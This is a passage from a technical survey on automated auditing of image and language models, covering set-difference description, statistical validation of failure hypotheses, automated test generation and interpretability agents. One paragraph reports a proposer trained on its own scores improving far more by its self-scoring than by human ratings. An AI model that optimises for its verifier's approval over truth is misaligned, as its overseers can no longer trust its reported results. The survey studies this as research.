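*CCDiff* (Bisht, Li et al., ICML 2026) replaces the language model's search with a statistical one. It first collects candidate concepts from a specialist vocabulary or a light captioning model, and filters them into a pool for each set. It then adapts canonical correlation analysis, a standard technique for finding the most strongly correlated combinations of variables in two datasets. CCDiff looks instead for the directions with the lowest correlation between the two sets, since these correspond to their differences. The final ranking also depends on how well a concept represents its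 own set.

Bisht and colleagues report that CCDiff matches or exceeds the accuracy of earlier methods, runs more than twice as fast, and uses no language-model tokens in the main search. That makes it attractive for comparing many pairs of sets, such as every class in a large dataset. But it can only choose among the concepts it has collected, so with a fixed vocabulary it has the same weakness as Domino.

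### When few images show the difference

In VisDiffBench, nearly every image in set A shows the difference, but in real data the difference may be rare. A fleet of cars, for example, may record a dangerous situation only once in thousands of images. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a new benchmark, AD-Diff Bench. It has 320 pairs of sets, 180 from web searches and 140 from driving datasets. Each image shows one marked object with some of its surroundings, and both sets in a pair contain the same type of object, such as cars. This keeps the rest of a busy street from hiding the relevant difference.

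Their system keeps VisDiff's two stages but uses newer models that anyone can download. Its top description was right 73% of the time on the web images, and 56% and 64% on the two groups of driving images. Showing the images directly to the proposer worked about as well as captioning them first. VisDiff needed captions partly because its vision-language models could take 40 images only as a single shrunken grid.

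Truetsch and colleagues then diluted 39 of the pairs by adding unrelated images of similar objects to both sets. Accuracy held steady until about half the images were unrelated, then fell quickly. None of the methods could reliably describe a difference present in very few images. Some important differences are far rarer. In nuImages, one of the driving datasets, only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances.

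The sampling explains much of the problem. The proposer receives 60 images from each set over three rounds, so if ambulances were this rare in set A, it would have about a 0.3% chance of receiving even one. The ranker checks every image, but it can only rank descriptions the proposer writes. Even a perfect description of a rare difference would score poorly, since one that fits 1% of A and none of B has an AUROC of just 0.505. D3's method of choosing examples with a classifier might help the proposer, but the ranking would still favour common differences.

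These methods can find moderately rare differences. Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore with pedestrians in Boston, as a company might before moving its cars from one city to the other. They found support for all eight top descriptions in the dataset's labels or in outside sources such as climate statistics. One of these, "people wearing t-shirts", was correct even though its AUROC was only about 0.54. Five of the eight were about construction work, so the list contained fewer than eight separate findings.

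Truetsch and colleagues also tried a single-stage version, in which one vision-language model looks at 100 images from each set and both proposes and ranks the differences. It is much faster on large datasets, but its accuracy fell sooner as the sets became more diluted. As a control, they mixed each pair of sets until the two were statistically identical. The single-stage version still named the original difference in 35% of cases, probably because the model recognised two kinds of image in the mixture and assigned one kind to each set.

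## Testing whether a proposed failure is real

A model can describe a difference that isn't there, as in Truetsch and colleagues' control, so a failure description is only a hypothesis until someone has tested it on data the proposer never received. The auditor sets that data aside at the start and has the verifier label it. The auditor then computes the error-rate gap, tests whether chance could explain it, and adjusts for the number of descriptions tested. Finally, the auditor tries the descriptions that pass on new inputs.

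### Measuring one gap

The data must be split before any failures are proposed, with one part used for proposing and the other for testing. A proposer picks up patterns that are in its examples only by chance, and those patterns will still be there if the test uses the same examples. For D5, Zhong and colleagues divide every collection of texts into two halves. The system proposes and filters its descriptions on one half, and human readers judge a selection of them on the other. Near-duplicates should stay in the same half. If each half contains five photographs of the same duck, a pattern specific to that duck will appear in both halves and pass the test.

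Suppose a proposer has studied the errors of a bird classifier and written 40 descriptions, one of which is "bird over water". The auditor has 400 held-out images. The verifier labels every image without knowing which ones the classifier got wrong.

| Verifier's label | Images | Errors | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird over water | 120 | 36 | 30.0% |
| Anything else | 280 | 44 | 15.7% |

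The error-rate gap is 14.3 percentage points. If the description were irrelevant, both groups would share the overall error rate of 80/400, or 20%, and the gap would vary by chance with a standard error of

√[0.2 × 0.8 × (1/120 + 1/280)] = 0.0436.

The observed gap is *z* = 0.143/0.0436 ≈ 3.27 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in a thousand tries (*p* ≈ 0.001).

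A minor failure can still produce a small *p*-value. The 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about 5 to 24 points, so the classifier's weakness over water could be minor or serious.

### Testing forty descriptions

An auditor that accepted every description with *p* below 0.05 would accept about two out of 40 even if all 40 were false. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125 here. This keeps the chance of accepting any false description below 5%. "Bird over water" passes with a *p*-value of 0.00106.

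The gap only just passes the Bonferroni threshold. It fails under Fisher's exact test, which uses the exact probabilities of the possible tables instead of a normal approximation and gives a *p*-value of about 0.0016. The auditor should therefore choose the test before looking at the results. The sample is also too small for a reliable verdict. If the true gap is exactly 14.3 points, a new set of 400 images would pass the threshold only about half the time, and raising that to 90% would take about 800 images.

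The correction has to cover every description tested on the held-out data, including unreported ones. This is another reason to split the data early. Rezaei and colleagues' tag search covers millions of combinations, but one run returned 132 failure modes. An auditor who tested those on images not used in the search would have to correct for only 132 tests.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary if the auditor can tolerate a few false descriptions in a long list. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted descriptions that are false. The auditor chooses a tolerable rate *q* and sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest. The limit for the *k*-th *p*-value is (*k*/*m*) × *q*. The auditor finds the largest *k* whose *p*-value is within its limit and accepts the descriptions with the *k* smallest *p*-values.

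With 40 descriptions and *q* = 0.05, the five smallest *p*-values might look like this, with the other 35 all above 0.05:

| Rank | *p*-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 (bird over water) | 0.0011 | 0.00250 | 0.00125 |
| 3 | 0.0041 | 0.00375 | 0.00125 |
| 4 | 0.0046 | 0.00500 | 0.00125 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.00625 | 0.00125 |

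Benjamini-Hochberg accepts four descriptions and Bonferroni accepts two. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts the third description, even though its p-value is above its limit, because the fourth description's p-value is within its own limit. The 5% false discovery rate is an average over many audits, so a particular list of four may contain no false descriptions or several.

This is how Zhong and colleagues confirmed the 13 D5 findings mentioned earlier. The system had produced 3,296 findings, far too many for people to check, so they spent about $1,500 on human ratings for 21 promising ones. Thirteen passed at a false discovery rate of 10%. That rate applies only to the 21 findings they tested, not to D5's other findings.

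Duplicate findings can weaken the guarantee in practice. D5 sometimes reports the same thing twice, for example that airline reviews mention rude and unprofessional staff and that they mention rude and unhelpful staff. Each extra wording of a true finding adds a small *p*-value to the list and loosens the limits for the findings below it. Ten versions of one real failure could let in a false description that a shorter list would have excluded. Merging duplicates before testing is safer.

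### Graded outcomes

Sometimes the outcome is a score instead of a right or wrong answer, such as an LLM judge's rating of each mistake's severity from 0 to 100. Comparing average scores assumes that the difference between 10 and 20 means as much as the difference between 80 and 90, and a judge's ratings rarely justify that assumption.

The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. Its statistic is equivalent to the AUROC that VisDiff uses, which here is the chance that a random example from inside the slice scores higher than one from outside. If the description is irrelevant, the expected value is 0.5, with a standard error of

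√[(*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)]

for *m* examples inside the slice and *n* outside, as long as there are few ties. For groups of 120 and 280, the standard error is 0.032. An AUROC of 0.60 would then be about 3.2 standard errors above chance, just short of the Bonferroni threshold for 40 descriptions.

Johnson and colleagues used this test, with a Bonferroni correction, to compare participants' ratings of how hard each group of images was to describe. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* uses it with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to compare two language models on held-out prompts.

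### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

So far, the example has treated the verifier's labels as correct. Suppose instead that the verifier recognises 85% of the images that really show a bird over water (its *sensitivity*) and correctly excludes 90% of the others (its *specificity*). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from 1978 to correct the share of answers that an LLM judge marks as right. The same formula corrects the size of a slice:

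true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The verifier labelled 120 of the 400 images, a share of 0.30, as showing a bird over water. Given its sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.90, the estimated true share is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.267, so about 107 images belong in the slice. About 91 of the 120 labelled images really show a bird over water, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.756. Of the 280 images the verifier left out, about 264 were correctly excluded, so the negative predictive value (NPV) is 0.943.

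Each group is therefore a mixture, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. Let *a* be the true error rate inside the slice and *b* the true rate outside. If the verifier's mistakes are independent of the subject model's, the error rate is PPV × *a* + (1 − PPV) × *b* among the labelled images and (1 − NPV) × *a* + NPV × *b* among the rest. Subtracting one from the other gives

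observed gap = true gap × (PPV + NPV − 1).

The factor here is 0.698, so an observed gap of 14.3 points implies a true gap of about 20.5 points. The corrected error rates are 35% inside the slice and 14.5% outside.

This raises the estimate without adding any evidence. The confidence interval widens by the same factor, to between 7 and 34 points, and the *p*-value doesn't change. That interval is still too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the verifier's sensitivity and specificity, which the auditor has to estimate from a calibration set, a sample that people have also labelled.

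Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this extra uncertainty. With a calibration set of 100 images from inside the slice and 100 from outside, the basic version of their formula gives an interval of about 18% to 35% for the slice's true share. Most images lie outside the slice, so errors in estimating specificity matter more here, and it would be better to take about 140 of the 200 calibration images from outside. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the split by first running a pilot with about ten examples of each kind.

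The correction matters most for rare failures, because a verifier that is good enough for a common slice can almost completely hide a failure in a rare one. If only 1% of images showed a bird over water, the same verifier would label almost 11% of all images that way, and only 8% of those labels would be right. A true gap of 20 points would then appear as about 1.5 points.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the verifier and the classifier make errors independently. Blurred photographs may confuse both. About 29 of the 120 labelled images don't belong in the slice. If the classifier gets about 60% of those wrong, its true error rate could be 20% both over water and elsewhere and still produce the numbers in the first table. The formula would still report a gap of 20.5 points. The auditor can detect this problem by comparing the classifier's error rate on the calibration images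 the verifier labelled correctly with its rate on those the verifier mislabelled.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) identifies a similar danger in comparisons between models. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and one that guesses has a *J* of 0. Since *J* is the denominator of the correction formula, a small *J* magnifies every error in the other numbers. Lee and colleagues show that a single calibration can be reused for different sets of answers if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler tested what happens when the mistakes also depend on which model wrote the answer.

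On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Applying one calibration to both models in this comparison could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough difference in *J* made the corrected estimate worse than the raw one.

An audit runs the same risk when an LLM judge labels which answers are wrong, because the judge may miss more errors inside the slice than outside. Suppose the true error rates are 30% inside and 20% outside, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of correct answers in both groups. If it catches 90% of errors outside the slice but only 50% inside, the measured error rates will be 18.5% inside and 22% outside, so the model will appear to do better inside the slice. Correcting both figures with the judge's accuracy outside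 the slice gives 15.9% and 20%, which widens the false gap. The auditor needs to calibrate the judge separately for each group, at least until there is evidence that it is equally accurate on both.

### Labelling the whole slice

In the worked example, the verifier labels every held-out image. Searching for a few images that fit the description and measuring the error rate on those would take less work, but the result would then depend on which images the search returns.

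The study by Johnson and colleagues shows how misleading a selected group can be. Participants described groups of photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They found the clustered groups easier to describe than groups of random errors, and their descriptions fitted an average of about 13 of the 20 images in a clustered group, compared with 8.8 in a random one.

Descriptions that fit the displayed images better were no more likely to be correct. Among the clustered groups, the rank correlation between fit and correctness was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

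To check the descriptions on other images, the researchers ranked photographs by their CLIP similarity to each description, inspected the best matches by hand, and kept up to 40 that fitted. But CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views highest, and these are also easy for a detector. The detector found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked highest for broccoli, but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared each sample with another sample that CLIP had retrieved, and judged 51% of the descriptions correct. When they compared the samples with all photographs of the object instead, only 37% were correct. A different way of searching raised the figure to 68%. Domino did best each time, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

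Labelling every example in the dataset avoids the search. Yang, Hong and colleagues built a tool called SemSlicer that does this for text, described in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), and they cite Johnson and colleagues' finding as a reason to want complete slices. A user who suspects that a toxicity classifier is unfair to comments about Muslims, for example, enters the criterion "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question. In SemSlicer's best automatic setting, GPT-4 answers the question for eight sample texts, and a smaller model, Flan-T5-XXL, uses those answers as examples while it labels the whole dataset. With 2024 models and prices, Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling 6,000 online comments costs about $1.70, compared with $432 for crowdworkers.

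SemSlicer was tested on 26 slices whose membership was already known. The best automatic setting had an average F1 of 71.6%, which rose to 75.9% when a person helped write the question. According to the known labels, the models being tested did significantly worse than average on seven of the slices. SemSlicer's labels revealed all seven and added one false alarm. Each test used a threshold of 0.05, so about one false alarm among 26 slices would be unsurprising.

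The accuracy figures for individual slices show the effect of the labelling errors. The first two slices below come from CivilComments, a collection of online comments, and the third comes from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers.

| Slice: texts that mention | SemSlicer's F1 | Accuracy, known labels | Accuracy, SemSlicer's labels | Accuracy on whole dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
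| Homosexual people | 40.9% | 82.8% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| White people | 78.7% | 81.4% | 78.1% | 93.5% |
| Gay people (false alarm) | 69.7% | 70.6% | 63.8% | 69.4% |

For comments about homosexual people, the labelling errors roughly halved the difference from the average, as the dilution formula would predict for a poor verifier. For comments about white people, the errors increased the difference, which independent mistakes cannot do. For comments about gay people, the errors produced an apparent failure where the known labels show none.

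The false alarm probably arose because the verifier applied the "gay" criterion too broadly and included sentences about trans people, a separate HateCheck slice on which the classifier was only 53.3% accurate. If SemSlicer had included all of those sentences in the "gay" slice, its F1 would have been about 70% and the classifier's accuracy on the slice about 63%, close to the reported figures. Averages such as F1 cannot reveal this mistake, but reading a few of the errors in the slice would.

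The known labels aren't perfect either. Yang and colleagues inspected 40 comments that SemSlicer had apparently included by mistake, and argue that 24 of them belonged in the slice. The human annotators had missed indirect references, such as "scripture" in a comment about Christians. Whether a slice is complete therefore depends on what people agree its description means. Johnson and colleagues wrote a guide to define their descriptions. For example, an image counted as "people feeding a giraffe" only if it showed a person, and food in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth.

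### Association and cause

A description can pass all these tests and still name the wrong cause. Photographers often have to stand far from birds on water, so those birds may look smaller. Suppose someone sorts the 400 images by distance as well:

| | Over water: errors/images | Elsewhere: errors/images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distant bird | 32/80 (40%) | 21/53 (40%) |
| Close bird | 4/40 (10%) | 23/227 (10%) |

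The totals are the same as before, and "bird over water" is still associated with more errors. But at a given distance, the background makes no difference. Birds over water have more errors because two thirds of them are distant, compared with about a fifth of the other birds. Collecting more photographs of close birds on lakes would therefore not fix the classifier.

Zhong and colleagues give a similar warning about D5's finding that women mention children or family more often than men when they write about happy moments. Women may simply mention people more often, in which case the finding is little evidence of a difference specific to family.

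Sorting the images by distance helps only if someone thinks to do it and the dataset has enough images of each kind. Another check is to test the model on new photographs from a different source, which are less likely to share quirks of the original collection, such as most of the lake pictures coming from one photographer. But distant birds are common on lakes everywhere, so the gap would probably appear in the new photographs too.

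Editing the images can help show whether the classifier fails because of the water background or because the birds are far away. The experimenter cuts out a bird, pastes it onto water and onto land at the same size, and runs the classifier on both versions. The bird is identical in both, so any change in the answer must come from the background or the editing. Suppose that among 100 birds, the classifier gets 25 wrong only over water and 5 wrong only over land. The other 70 have the same result on both backgrounds, so they don't show which background is harder. If the background didn't matter, the 30 changes should divide roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would have a probability of about 0.0003. If distance is the real cause, changing the background should make little difference, but enlarging the bird should reduce the errors.

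Zhong and colleagues made an edit of this kind when they took their work messages and removed the links, after which a spam classifier stopped flagging the messages. Text is easier to edit cleanly than photographs. A pasted bird may have a visible outline or the wrong lighting, and these flaws, rather than the new background, may change the classifier's answer. As a control, the experimenter can paste each bird onto a second land background. If that changes as many answers as the move to water, the editing itself is probably responsible.

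The cause matters more for repairing the classifier than for deciding when to distrust it. As long as future photographs resemble the tested ones, a user can rely on "bird over water" to decide when to distrust the classifier, but someone trying to repair it needs to know that the problem is distance.

### Sending failed tests back to the proposer

A failed test can help improve the next description. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should retrieve counter-evidence (examples that contradict the user's hypothesis), because most tools retrieve examples similar to the supporting ones. One of their participants asked for other images from the dataset to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was".

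An automated auditor can give the same material to its proposer. For "bird over water", it would return the 84 images that fit the description but the classifier got right, and the 44 errors that the description doesn't cover. Distant birds make up 32 of the 36 errors inside the slice but only 48 of the 84 successes, which suggests that distance matters. They also make up 21 of the 44 errors outside it, which suggests that the presence of water is not important. The proposer can then replace the description with "small, distant bird". The self-reflective agent mentioned earlier also tests its revised hypotheses on new cases of its own.

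The revised description must be tested on fresh data, because the proposer has received the results for the 400 images and they are no longer held out. A stricter threshold for the extra attempts does not fully correct for this. A safer design divides the data into three parts: one for proposing, one for feedback, which the auditor can reuse, and one for a single final test.

Users sometimes revise a slice because they realise they want to study something different. Yang and colleagues worked with a researcher who wanted to study texts about gender. SemSlicer returned many texts that merely contained gendered pronouns, and the researcher realised they were more interested in imbalances of power. Three new slices took seven minutes to produce, and the researcher agreed with most of their contents.

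Feedback can also train the proposer to write descriptions that the verifier scores highly rather than ones that are true. In a small experiment, Zhong and colleagues had a language model write several descriptions of the difference between groups of four texts, score them itself, and train on the highest-scoring ones. The descriptions' average validity rose from 0.22 to 0.37 by the model's own scoring but only from 0.07 to 0.10 by human ratings, a gain one-fifth as large. Further rounds could widen the gap between the two measures if the proposer and verifier share the same mistakes.

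## Generating new test cases when no errors have been collected

An auditor that can only query the subject model has to write its own inputs and work out the correct answers. It may then find failures on unrelated topics and have to decide what, if anything, they have in common.

Early systems left most of the judgement to a person. Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced AdaTest for text models in 2022. In it, a language model suggests tests similar to those that have already exposed failures, and the user decides which are valid and which to pursue. AdaVision applies the idea to image models. The user describes a kind of image, the system retrieves matching photographs, and a language model suggests related descriptions to try next. A person checks the answers, which makes them fairly reliable but limits how much the audit can cover.

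### Finding failures without an answer key

If a model gives the same output for two inputs that should have different outputs, at least one output is wrong, and the auditor doesn't need to know which. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) used this observation to build MultiMon, a system they describe in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*. They tested CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators used to encode prompts. If CLIP gives "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" almost the same embedding, a generator that relies on it will have trouble distinguishing them.

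MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a collection. Among the pairs that a second text model rates below 0.7 in similarity, it keeps the 150 that CLIP encodes most alike. It doesn't need to generate images, which took some systems over a minute each. GPT-4 then reads the pairs, lists the general kinds of mistake, and writes new pairs for each kind. From two collections of sentences, GPT-4 named 14 systematic failures, including ignoring negation, spatial relations and quantifiers such as "few" and "many".

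To score a description, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 write 82 new sentence pairs from it and counted a pair as a success if its CLIP similarity was above 0.88. Twelve of the 14 descriptions succeeded at least half the time, and seven at least three quarters of the time. This is a useful test of whether a description is specific enough to reproduce the failure, but it doesn't check that the two sentences differ in meaning, so two paraphrases would also count as a success.

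A blind comparison gives stronger evidence. The researchers took 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a version that started with random captions, and ran each pair through one of four image generators. Two of the researchers labelled the images without knowing which version had produced the pair. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and about 20% of the other version's pairs.

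Without the collected pairs, language models named only two of the 14 failures, and the resulting descriptions had an average success rate of 29.3%. GH-ESD did better with general knowledge than with the data, but the quirks of a text encoder are probably harder to guess than the familiar problems of object detectors.

MultiMon can only find failures where a model gives the same output for inputs that should produce different ones. If a model gives a different wrong answer to every counting question, no two outputs will match and MultiMon will miss the problem.

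### Choosing the next question

An auditor that tests one question at a time may keep finding the same mistake if its questions stay close to earlier failures, but if it changes subject every time, it may never collect enough examples to show a pattern.

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats test generation as a search with a fixed budget of 100 steps for each starting benchmark. The system, ProbeLLM, starts with benchmark questions that the subject model got wrong. A language model, the generator, then writes new questions based on earlier ones, so the questions form a tree. In a "Macro" step, the generator receives representative examples of what the search has covered and writes a question on a different topic. In a "Micro" step, it keeps the topic and changes details such as names or attributes.

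At each branching point *u*, the program follows the branch *v* with the highest score:

score(*v*) = *E*(*v*)/*N*(*v*) + *β* √[ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*)]

*N* is the number of questions the search has generated from that point, *E* is how many of those the subject model got wrong, and *β* sets how much weight exploration gets. The search uses the same rule to choose between Macro and Micro.

Suppose one branch has produced 12 failures in 20 attempts and another has produced 2 in 4, under a parent with 40 attempts. With *β* = 0.5, their scores are 0.81 and 0.98. The search tries the second branch next, even though its failure rate is lower, because four attempts are too few to judge it.

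With Llama 3.1 8B as the subject model, 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions produced errors, depending on the benchmark. The range was 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier system that writes harder questions about topics the model has failed on. These figures measure how efficiently each system finds errors. They are not estimates of how often Llama is wrong in ordinary use, because the search targets questions that Llama is likely to fail.

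Another option is to train the auditor by reinforcement learning, which reinforces the attempts that earn a high reward. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does this with AuditDM. Its auditor, Gemma 3 4B, is a small vision-language model that learns to write both questions about images and instructions for generating or editing images. The auditor earns a reward of 1 if the subject model's answer differs in meaning from the consensus of several other models, and 0 otherwise.

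In a test on PaliGemma2-3B, the auditor generated one new image-question pair from each of 20,000 existing pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied reference answers, and people checked the cases where the two disagreed. By this measure, 91.1% of the new pairs exposed an error, compared with 21.4% for an untrained version of the auditor whose prompts asked for challenging material.

AuditDM's reward doesn't favour variety, whereas the reward in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* does:

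reward = *λ*₁ (*d*₁ + *d*₂) *V* (1 − *C*) − *λ*₂ (1 − *V*)

*V* is 1 if the verifier considers the question valid, *C* is 1 if it considers the subject model's answer correct, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are weights. The questioner earns a positive reward only for a valid question that the subject model gets wrong. The size of that reward depends on two measures of variety, *d*₁ and *d*₂. *d*₁ is 1 minus the question's highest similarity to any earlier failure on the same image. *d*₂ is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of stored questions with the same first two words. For example, if nine stored questions begin with "How many", a new question that begins the same way has a *d*₂ of 0.1.

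The researchers retrained the questioner with parts of the reward removed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was both the questioner and the subject model, and the images were 1,000 everyday photographs.

| Reward | Valid questions | Failure rate on valid questions | Variety of openings | Skills probed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No variety terms | 89.7% | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |
| Variety of meaning only | 87.2% | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
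| Full reward | 83.4% | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |
| Full reward without the penalty for invalid questions | 75.8% | 47.5% | 0.56 | 123 |

Without the variety terms, the questioner settled on a few templates that reliably caused mistakes. This version had the highest failure rate but covered the fewest skills, so failure rate alone is a poor way to choose an auditor. AuditDM's 91.1% is therefore weak evidence of how many different weaknesses it found, although Liu and colleagues report more than 20 types of failure.

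A low failure rate can also mean that the questioner is too weak to ask hard enough questions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a stronger subject model, had a failure rate of 29.4% with a questioner of 3 billion parameters and 39.0% with one of 7 billion.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Wrong reference answers are especially harmful in a search that rewards failures, because each correct answer marked wrong leads the search to produce more questions of the same kind.

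ProbeLLM reduces this risk by asking only questions with definite answers, which the generator can check by searching the web or running code. In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and judged the subject models' answers. Five annotators checked a sample, rated 93.6% of the reference answers correct, and agreed with all of the judge's decisions.

The remaining 6.4% matters more for strong models because they have fewer genuine failures. DeepSeek-V3.2 was marked wrong on 36% of the questions generated from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge. If it answered correctly wherever the reference answer was wrong, about 18% of its apparent failures would actually be correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, which was marked wrong on 86%, the figure would be at most about 7%.

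ProbeLLM's results with other generators may show this effect. GPT-5.2, now the subject model, averaged a 32% error rate on questions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% on questions from Llama 3.3 70B. The other three subject models also did worse on Llama's questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that stronger generators expose more failures, but Llama is the older and generally weaker model, so it may have written more wrong reference answers. Human ratings for each generator would help settle the question, but they don't report them.

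AuditDM has no reference answers during training, so it relies on the assumptions that a question is answerable when the other models agree on an answer, and that the subject model is rarely right when all the others are wrong. Liu and colleagues tested these assumptions by checking 1,000 disagreements by hand. Of these, 81.3% were real failures, 11.5% came from ambiguous questions to which both answers were acceptable, and 7.2% came from questions that couldn't be answered from the image.

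This is hard to reconcile with the 91.1% success rate, which is a share of all generated pairs, not just those that caused disagreement. The figures probably conflict because people rechecked only the pairs on which Gemini and GPT-5 disagreed. If both gave the same answer to an ambiguous question, nobody checked it. The 81.3% is the safer estimate of how many of AuditDM's reported failures are real. The trained auditor is still probably far better than the prompted one, whose 21.4% may be inflated in the same way.

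Each question from the reinforcement-learning questioner must pass an explicit validity check, which requires it to be grammatical, ask one thing, depend on the image and have an unambiguous answer. The verifier then judges the subject model's answer against the image. For the final scores, the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash, which had played no part in the training.

Gemini agreed with human annotators on 80% of judgements about validity and 75% of judgements about failure. The questioner achieved a failure rate of 47.6%, compared with 39.9% for ConMe, the most effective method without reinforcement learning. The paper reports that its human study confirms the improvement. But a difference of about eight points is small when the judge disagrees with people about failure a quarter of the time, especially if it makes more mistakes on complicated questions, which the trained questioner writes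 more often. One example asks for the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Photographs rarely show which way is north, so a wrong answer may not reveal much about the subject model's vision.

### From scattered failures to a description

ProbeLLM has GPT-5.2 describe how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer, and embeds that description together with the question, because grouping failures by the question's text alone would mostly sort them by topic. A clustering program then finds dense groups of failures and leaves out isolated ones.

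A language model describes each cluster from a few failures at its centre and several at its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the subject model answered correctly. These pairs are meant to stop the language model from overgeneralising. For example, if the subject model fails to convert one unusual unit but converts a common one correctly, the description "fails at unit conversion" is too broad.

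Some of the resulting clusters are very specific. One for GPT-5.2 concerns hyperfine splitting in electron paramagnetic resonance spectroscopy, which few testers would think to check. However, between 32% and 51% of failures didn't fit any cluster, depending on the subject model. For Llama 3.1 8B the share was 37%, compared with 61% for the failures AutoDetect found.

Annotators who saw four failures from one cluster and one from another picked out the odd one 93% of the time. They rated the descriptions 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the examples. The clusters are therefore coherent, but neither test measures an error-rate gap, because the annotators looked only at failures.

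Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that requires little evidence to confirm a failure mode. After finding one failure, they need only one more among *n* similar questions. If the subject model fails each of those questions independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one more failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If a model got 10% of all questions wrong at random, testing 20 similar questions would therefore produce a confirmation 88% of the time. A better test would have the generator write new questions that fit the description and others that narrowly miss it, then compare the error rates.

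AuditDM describes failures more broadly, using Gemma 3 to assign each one a cause and a category, which allows comparisons between models. PaliGemma2's 28-billion-parameter version did better than the 3-billion version on world knowledge and reading clocks, but worse on counting and colour recognition. The edited images give more specific evidence, such as cases where a small change to an object unrelated to the question made the larger model fail while the smaller one still answered correctly.

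The reinforcement-learning paper sorts questions by the skills they require. A vision-language model lists the skills for each valid question, and a program merges similar ones. The trained questioner covered 126 skills, and the best baseline, an untrained questioner, covered 109. These counts include every skill the questions tested, whether or not the subject model failed, although the paper's conclusion calls them "failures".

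Two versions of the trained questioner together covered 11 skills that no baseline did, such as detecting damage and judging whether connectors are joined. The baselines covered six that neither trained version did. The count excludes skills with 20 or fewer questions, so a baseline may have asked a few questions about some of the 11. The second trained version, which first learned from existing collections of hard questions, covered 109 skills, the same number as the untrained questioner.

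Most of the 11 skills are weak descriptions of the subject model's failures. The model failed about 50% of the questions that required them, compared with 47.6% of all the questions from the main trained questioner. So "fails at detecting damage" is true about half the time, but the model does almost as badly on the rest of the questions.

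## Agents that design their own experiments

Here, an *agent* is a language model or vision-language model that writes and runs programs over many steps and chooses what to try next. The systems in the previous section collect failures and then look for what they have in common. An agent can instead start with a hypothesis about the subject model, make inputs that should disprove it if it is false, and revise it when the scores contradict it. The agents below study image models, though others audit language models for hidden behaviour.

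### The loop and its tools

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced MAIA, which they believe was the first agent that could use images as well as text to study networks. The user gives it a task in ordinary language, such as finding the contexts in which a classifier fails to recognise labradors. GPT-4V, the vision-language model that runs MAIA, also receives instructions for a small library of Python functions. It replies with a list of hypotheses and a short program to test them. The program produces images and scores, which GPT-4V uses to update the list and write the next program. It repeats this until it judges a hypothesis confirmed, then writes a final description.

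The library has five main tools:

- Query the subject model, which returns a score for each image.
- Fetch the 15 images from ImageNet that score highest.
- Generate new images from a text prompt.
- Edit an image according to an instruction, such as replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt.
- Describe an image or summarise what several have in common. A fresh copy of GPT-4V does this without knowing the hypotheses, so they can't influence what it reports.

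*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* presents MAIA's successor, SAIA, and includes a run on a teddy bear detector. SAIA can begin such a run by fetching the highest-scoring photographs and listing what might explain their scores. To test whether the surroundings matter, it could write a program like this:

```python
prompts = ["a teddy bear on a classroom shelf",
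           "a teddy bear on a garage shelf"]
images = tools.text2image(prompts)
scores, images = system.call_classifier(images)
for score, image in zip(scores, images):
    tools.display(image, f"Score: {score}")
```

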